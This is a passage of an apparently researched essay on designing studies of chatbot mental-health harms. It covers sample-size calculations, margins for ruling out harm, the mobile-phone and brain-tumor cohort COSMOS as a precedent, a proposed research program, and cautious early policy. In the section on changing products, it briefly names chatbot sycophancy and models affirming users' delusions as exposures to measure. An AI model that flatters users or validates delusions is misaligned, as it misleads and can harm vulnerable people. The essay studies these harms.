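cases = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ [share of heavy users × share of others × (ln 2)²]

If half the participants are heavy users, the study needs 7.84 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.48) ≈ 65 cases. Suppose psychosis develops each year in 50 per 100,000 heavy users and 25 per 100,000 other participants, or 37.5 per 100,000 on average. Then 65 cases would take about 174,000 *person-years*, where one person-year is one person followed for one year. The study could reach that total by following 58,000 people for three years.

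If only 5% are heavy users, the study needs about 344 cases. At an average rate of 26.25 per 100,000, that takes about 1.3 million person-years. Researchers can therefore save a lot of work by deliberately inviting heavy users. Both figures assume that the risk doubles as soon as heavy use begins. If the harm takes five years to appear, the early years of a new user's follow-up contribute almost nothing.

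### Ruling out harm

A study may find no significant difference only because it was too small, so that result doesn't show that there is no harm. To rule out harm, researchers must first choose the smallest effect that would matter, called the *margin*, and then show that the whole range of plausible effects is smaller than that.

For loneliness, 0.1 standard deviations is a reasonable margin. If 20% of people are lonely enough to worry about and everyone's score gets worse by that much, the figure rises to about 23%. Among 100 million users, that would be 3 million more lonely people. Others might prefer a margin of 0.2, which requires only a quarter as many participants. Researchers should publish their choice before they see any results. Otherwise a company could pick a margin wide enough to excuse its product, or a campaigner could pick one too narrow for any study to meet.

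The trial has to pass two tests, one showing that chatbots don't raise loneliness by 0.1 or more and one showing that they don't lower it by that much. With each test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of passing both, the formula becomes:

people per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,713

This assumes that the true effect is zero. If chatbots make people lonelier by 0.05, showing that the harm is smaller than 0.1 would take almost 5,000 people per group.

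By this standard, Kirk and colleagues' trial already rules out an average effect of 0.1 on emotional health from using a warm chatbot instead of a cold one for four weeks. The small Replika trial could rule out only much larger effects.

An increase in a rare illness is harder to rule out. To exclude a 50% rise in psychosis, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a cohort would need about 600,000 person-years if half the participants were heavy users and about 3.2 million if only 5% were. No chatbot study is close to that size, but a study of mobile phones has shown that one on a similar scale is possible.

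### Mobile phones and brain tumors

Mobile phones came into use in 1987 and were almost universal in developed countries by 2006, according to *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and the World Health Organization's programme* (2026). A phone held to the ear sends radio waves into the head. The waves are too weak to damage DNA directly, but people worried that years of calls might cause brain tumors, particularly a cancer called glioma.

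The first large studies of mobile phones and brain tumors were case-control studies. The biggest, Interphone, covered 13 countries. It found no increased risk for 95% of participants, but more glioma among the 5% who reported the most calls, at least 1,640 hours in total. *Mobile Phones, Brain Tumors, and the Interphone Study* (Swerdlow, Feychting and colleagues, 2011) criticized its methods. Phone company records showed that the heaviest users had overestimated their calls more than fourfold, and glioma patients tended to overestimate their use in the more distant past. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified the radio waves that phones emit as "possibly carcinogenic."

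*Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* (Feychting, Schüz and colleagues, 2024) reports on COSMOS, a cohort study designed to avoid these problems. Between 2007 and 2012, the researchers recruited people in five countries, and in several of them they deliberately invited heavy phone users. They asked participants about their past calls and used three months of phone company records to correct the answers. Then they looked for tumors in national cancer registers. Among 264,574 people followed for a total of 1.84 million person-years, they found only 149 gliomas.

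| Comparison in COSMOS | Relative risk of glioma | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional 100 hours of calls | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Heaviest quarter of users against lightest half | 0.92 | 0.58 to 1.44 |
| Heaviest tenth against lightest half | 1.07 | 0.62 to 1.86 |
| At least 15 years of use against less than 10 | 0.97 | 0.62 to 1.52 |

Even a study this large could not rule out an 86% increase in glioma among the heaviest tenth of users. But only about 8 in 100,000 participants developed glioma each year, so an 86% increase would mean about 7 extra cases a year among 100,000 heavy users.

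Other evidence narrows the range. For the World Health Organization, Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues reviewed 63 papers in *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* and estimated a relative risk of 1.01 for phone users, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.13. They also checked national cancer rates. Nearly everyone has a phone, so a relative risk above 1.5 after ten years of use would have caused a visible rise in glioma, and there wasn't one. *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* found that the rates of most brain tumors in the United States stayed stable from 2000 to 2021, but it could not completely exclude a weak link with some benign tumors.

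An American animal study had seemed to show a risk, because it found more of certain rare tumors in male rats exposed to very strong radio waves. Korean and Japanese teams repeated the study with the same strain of rat and the same signal, and found no such effect (ARPANSA, *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer*, 2026).

Karipidis and colleagues concluded with "moderate certainty" that phones probably don't cause these tumors. One of them, Mark Elwood, explains in the Science Media Centre's *Mobile phones not linked to brain cancers, WHO-commissioned review finds* that the only higher rating is reserved for questions tested in randomized trials. On the Surgeon General's scale, the evidence on phones and glioma would probably get the fourth grade, "suggestive of no causal relationship."

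Some scientists still disagree. Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use*, argue that brain tumors take around 30 years to develop, so almost every patient studied must already have had a tumor when they got their first phone. Phones might make such tumors grow faster, which would bring the diagnosis forward without causing extra tumors. In adults, glioma becomes at most about 5% more common with each year of age, so a diagnosis that comes *s* years early produces this relative risk:

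relative risk = e^(0.05 × s)

If the disease appears three years early, the relative risk is 1.16, and it would have to appear about 14 years early for the relative risk to reach 2. A study the size of COSMOS could easily miss a real harm of this kind. The objection is reasonable, but Kundi and Hutter's positive evidence is weak. They dismiss the cohort studies and rely on four sets of case-control results, which are vulnerable to the memory errors found in Interphone. Their theory also predicts relative risks above 1, near 1 or below 1 depending on the ages studied, so hardly any study of patients could refute it. They concede that testing it this way would be difficult or hardly feasible.

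COSMOS took 17 years from its first recruits to its first results on tumors. IARC may reconsider its 2011 classification, but not before late 2027, according to the trade newsletter Microwave News. Chatbot researchers could work with industry as COSMOS did. Phone companies supplied call records with participants' consent, and some helped fund the study through public agencies, under contracts that guaranteed the scientists' independence.

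### A program for chatbots

The table below matches each suspected harm with the study design most likely to give a useful answer. The dates are estimates that assume funding and ethics approval in 2027 and recruitment in several cities at once.

| Suspected harm | Best design | Main data | Minimum size | Earliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Year-long trial that helps regular users cut down | Loneliness scores before, during and after; chat logs | 1,570 per group to detect an effect of 0.1, or 1,713 to rule one out | 2029 |
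| Emotional dependence | Trial that varies a chatbot's warmth or memory | A questionnaire checked against clinical interviews; distress during a planned break | 1,570 per group, after a study to validate the questionnaire | 2030 |
| Depression | Cohort that starts before heavy use | Regular questionnaires, chat logs, medical records | 3,840 heavy users and as many others, to detect a relative risk of 1.2 | 2031 for harm within two years, about 2040 for harm within ten |
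| Psychosis | Case-control study of first episodes | Chat logs from before the first symptoms; sleep and drug use | 283 patients and 283 controls | 2029 |
| Suicide attempts | Case-crossover study | Chat logs from just before the attempt and from an earlier period | About 345 patients | 2029 |

The figure for depression assumes that 10% of people who aren't heavy users become depressed during the study, compared with 12% of heavy users. The figure for suicide attempts assumes that heavy use doubles the risk. A case-crossover study counts only patients who used a chatbot heavily in one period but not the other, and it needs [1.96 × 3 + 2 × 0.84 × √2]² ≈ 69 of them. If one patient in five qualifies, the study needs 345 patients in total.

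These are minimums for a single comparison. Studying teenagers separately, or people who have been ill before, would take about the same number again for each group. A significant result would not settle the matter by itself. If the psychosis study found an odds ratio of 2, the E-value would be about 3.4, so a confounder such as severe sleep loss could still explain the link. A second study, in another country and with good measurements of sleep, would have to find the same link. A cohort study could then check whether heavy use came before the psychosis.

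Loneliness and depression that take ten years to develop are the hardest to study, because nobody has used ChatGPT for that long yet. Its first users will reach ten years in late 2032. If researchers recruited them then, they could have chat logs going back to 2022, but no record of how lonely these people were at the start. The cheapest useful step now is to add a few questions about chatbots to large surveys that already follow the same people's health every year, because researchers can't go back and ask them later.

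### A product that keeps changing

A ten-year study would measure chatbots that no longer existed by the time it ended. GPT-4o lasted less than two years in ChatGPT, and a participant who joined a study in 2027 might use dozens of models before 2037. If the study found harm, the company could reply, perhaps correctly, that it had fixed the problem years earlier. Critics could also be right that newer models were more dangerous, even if the study found no harm.

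Phone researchers had the same difficulty. The National Toxicology Program's *Cell Phone Radio Frequency Radiation* says the equipment in the American rat study imitated 2G and 3G phones and doesn't represent 4G or 5G. But each new generation of phones generally exposed the head to less radiation during calls, and Feychting and colleagues note that the largest drop, from 2G to 3G, was orders of magnitude. If the old phones didn't cause tumors, newer ones are less likely to. We can't make the same argument about chatbots. Newer models affirm delusions less often in some tests, but a chatbot that remembers years of conversations might create more attachment than one that doesn't remember previous days.

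Cigarettes changed too. Filter cigarettes had less than 1% of the American market in 1950 and about half of it by 1960, so the men in the first cohort studies had mostly smoked unfiltered cigarettes, which were disappearing. The findings still applied, because filter cigarettes also delivered nicotine and smoke from burning tobacco, and people still inhaled it for decades. But the new design did alter the harm somewhat. In 2014 the Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarettes since the 1950s had raised smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, the type of lung cancer that Hammond and Horn had set aside as less closely related to smoking.

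Chatbot studies should therefore concentrate on features that are likely to outlast any one model, such as sycophancy, memory, a human-like persona and constant availability. One trial could test two of these features by randomly assigning people to a chatbot with normal or reduced sycophancy and, separately, with or without memory. With about 785 people in each of the four combinations, or 3,140 in all, the trial could detect an effect of 0.1 from either feature, because every participant contributes to both comparisons. Detecting whether memory increases the effect of sycophancy by 0.1 would take four times as many people. Reducing a feature people already use is easier to defend to an ethics committee than adding more of it.

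Researchers running cohort studies could score every new model on the same test of sycophancy, then use those scores to weight the hours in each person's logs. Someone who spends 200 hours with a model that scores 0.8 and 100 hours with one that scores 0.2 has a total exposure of 200 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 180. Someone who spends all 300 hours with the second model has a total of 60, a third as much. If people with higher totals became more isolated across many different models, the finding would still be useful after all those models had been retired.

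The score could mislead researchers, as tar ratings did, for example if it measured flattery instead of how readily a model accepts delusions. Researchers would have to use short trials to check the scores against changes in real users, and repeat the check when people began to use chatbots in new ways.

### Research under way

The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference on October 19 and 20, 2026. The psychologist Zak Stein founded the coalition with campaign groups and a research center at the University of North Carolina. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group that supports the coalition, announced it in February as the "AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition." The coalition has since dropped "Harms" from its name.

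According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the organizers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. Participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking and learning
- relationships and attachment
- emotions and identity
- overreliance and dependence
- knowledge and information
- the development of children and adolescents

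They also plan to share research infrastructure, help coordinate funding and keep a literature review up to date. This could be valuable, because small teams with incompatible questionnaires can't easily pool their results. But the seven areas are only subjects, without study designs, sizes or dates.

The coalition also has to show that it would accept evidence of little or no harm. An official of the Future of Life Institute, one of the conference's partners, said, "We are in a public health emergency," which the evidence doesn't yet establish. The coalition describes its literature review as a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy. Advocates may be right, and they often pay for work that nobody else will fund. Still, their results would be much more convincing if they published their margins in advance, measured benefits as well as harms, and promised to release null results, and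 we should ask the same of OpenAI.

One of the organizers, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, has surveyed more than 2,000 middle school students in one state. More than half used chatbots, and about two to four in each classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. If he surveyed the same students again every year, this survey could begin a cohort study.

More than 30 specialists at a World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 recommended tracking long-term outcomes, such as emotional dependence, for both general assistants and mental health apps. In July, Jake Linardon and 19 colleagues called in *The Lancet Psychiatry* for comparative trials and standard safety tests of AI in mental health care. Brown University (2025) launched ARIA, an institute on AI and mental health, with a five-year, $20 million grant from the National Science Foundation that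 should last until about 2030. A five-year grant can pay for most of the trials in the table above but not for a ten-year cohort.

Researchers still have no agreed list of harms and no methods to measure them, the psychiatrist John Torous said on the panel described in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. Torous, a co-author of the *Lancet Psychiatry* paper, also thinks they focus too much on suicide and too little on less severe but still significant problems.

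### Acting before the answers arrive

Even if everything goes well, the first answers in the table are more than two years away. Prinstein (2025) told the US Senate that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act," because decades of research on child development already give reasons for concern. His argument is strongest for children, who can't easily judge the risk and may miss chances to learn to get along with other people. But most of that research is about children's friendships with other people, and we can't tell from it how many hours with a chatbot are harmful, or whether a lonely child is better off with one than with nobody.

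Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma." If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, people may come to serious harm in the meantime. Hill's point about the cost of mistakes suggests a rough rule, which is to act when

probability that the harm is real × harm prevented > cost of acting

By this rule, some measures are worth taking on very little evidence. The National Academy of Medicine's panelists suggested that chatbots should never give information on lethal methods of suicide or claim to be licensed therapists. Few users would probably lose anything important as a result. Likewise, people who worried about mobile phones in 2011 could cheaply and easily use a headset, whereas banning phones would have been an enormous mistake.

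Other suggestions from the panel could do harm. A limit on conversation time might interrupt a delusional spiral, but might also cut off someone who is suicidal at three in the morning. Resetting a chatbot's memory every day may make users less attached to it, but someone who uses it to prepare for therapy would have to explain their childhood again each time. And if a chatbot responds to every sign of distress with a crisis line number, people may stop telling it how they feel.

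A ban could be wrong even if scientists had proved that chatbots cause harm. Suppose companion chatbots make 10,000 of their million users depressed but relieve the depression of 20,000 others. A ban would leave 10,000 more people depressed, unless those who lost their chatbot found help elsewhere. It would be better to find out which users are at risk and change the product for them.

Well-meant advice about cigarettes also went wrong. In 1981 the Surgeon General's report advised smokers who couldn't or wouldn't quit to switch to brands with less tar, though nobody had run a trial to see whether switching helped. The report warned them not to compensate by smoking more, but many did, and low-tar brands carried about the same risk of fatal lung cancer as medium-tar ones. Some smokers may have switched when they would otherwise have quit.

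Chatbot companies could avoid repeating this by introducing safety measures to a randomly chosen group of users first. If OpenAI wants to add a reminder to take a break after an hour, for example, it could give the reminder to a random half of its users for the first six months and ask a few thousand people in each half about their sleep and loneliness before and after. The other half would wait six months for a reminder that might not help them. If the reminder worked, everyone would get it, and if it made people feel worse, OpenAI could drop it before it reached the rest.
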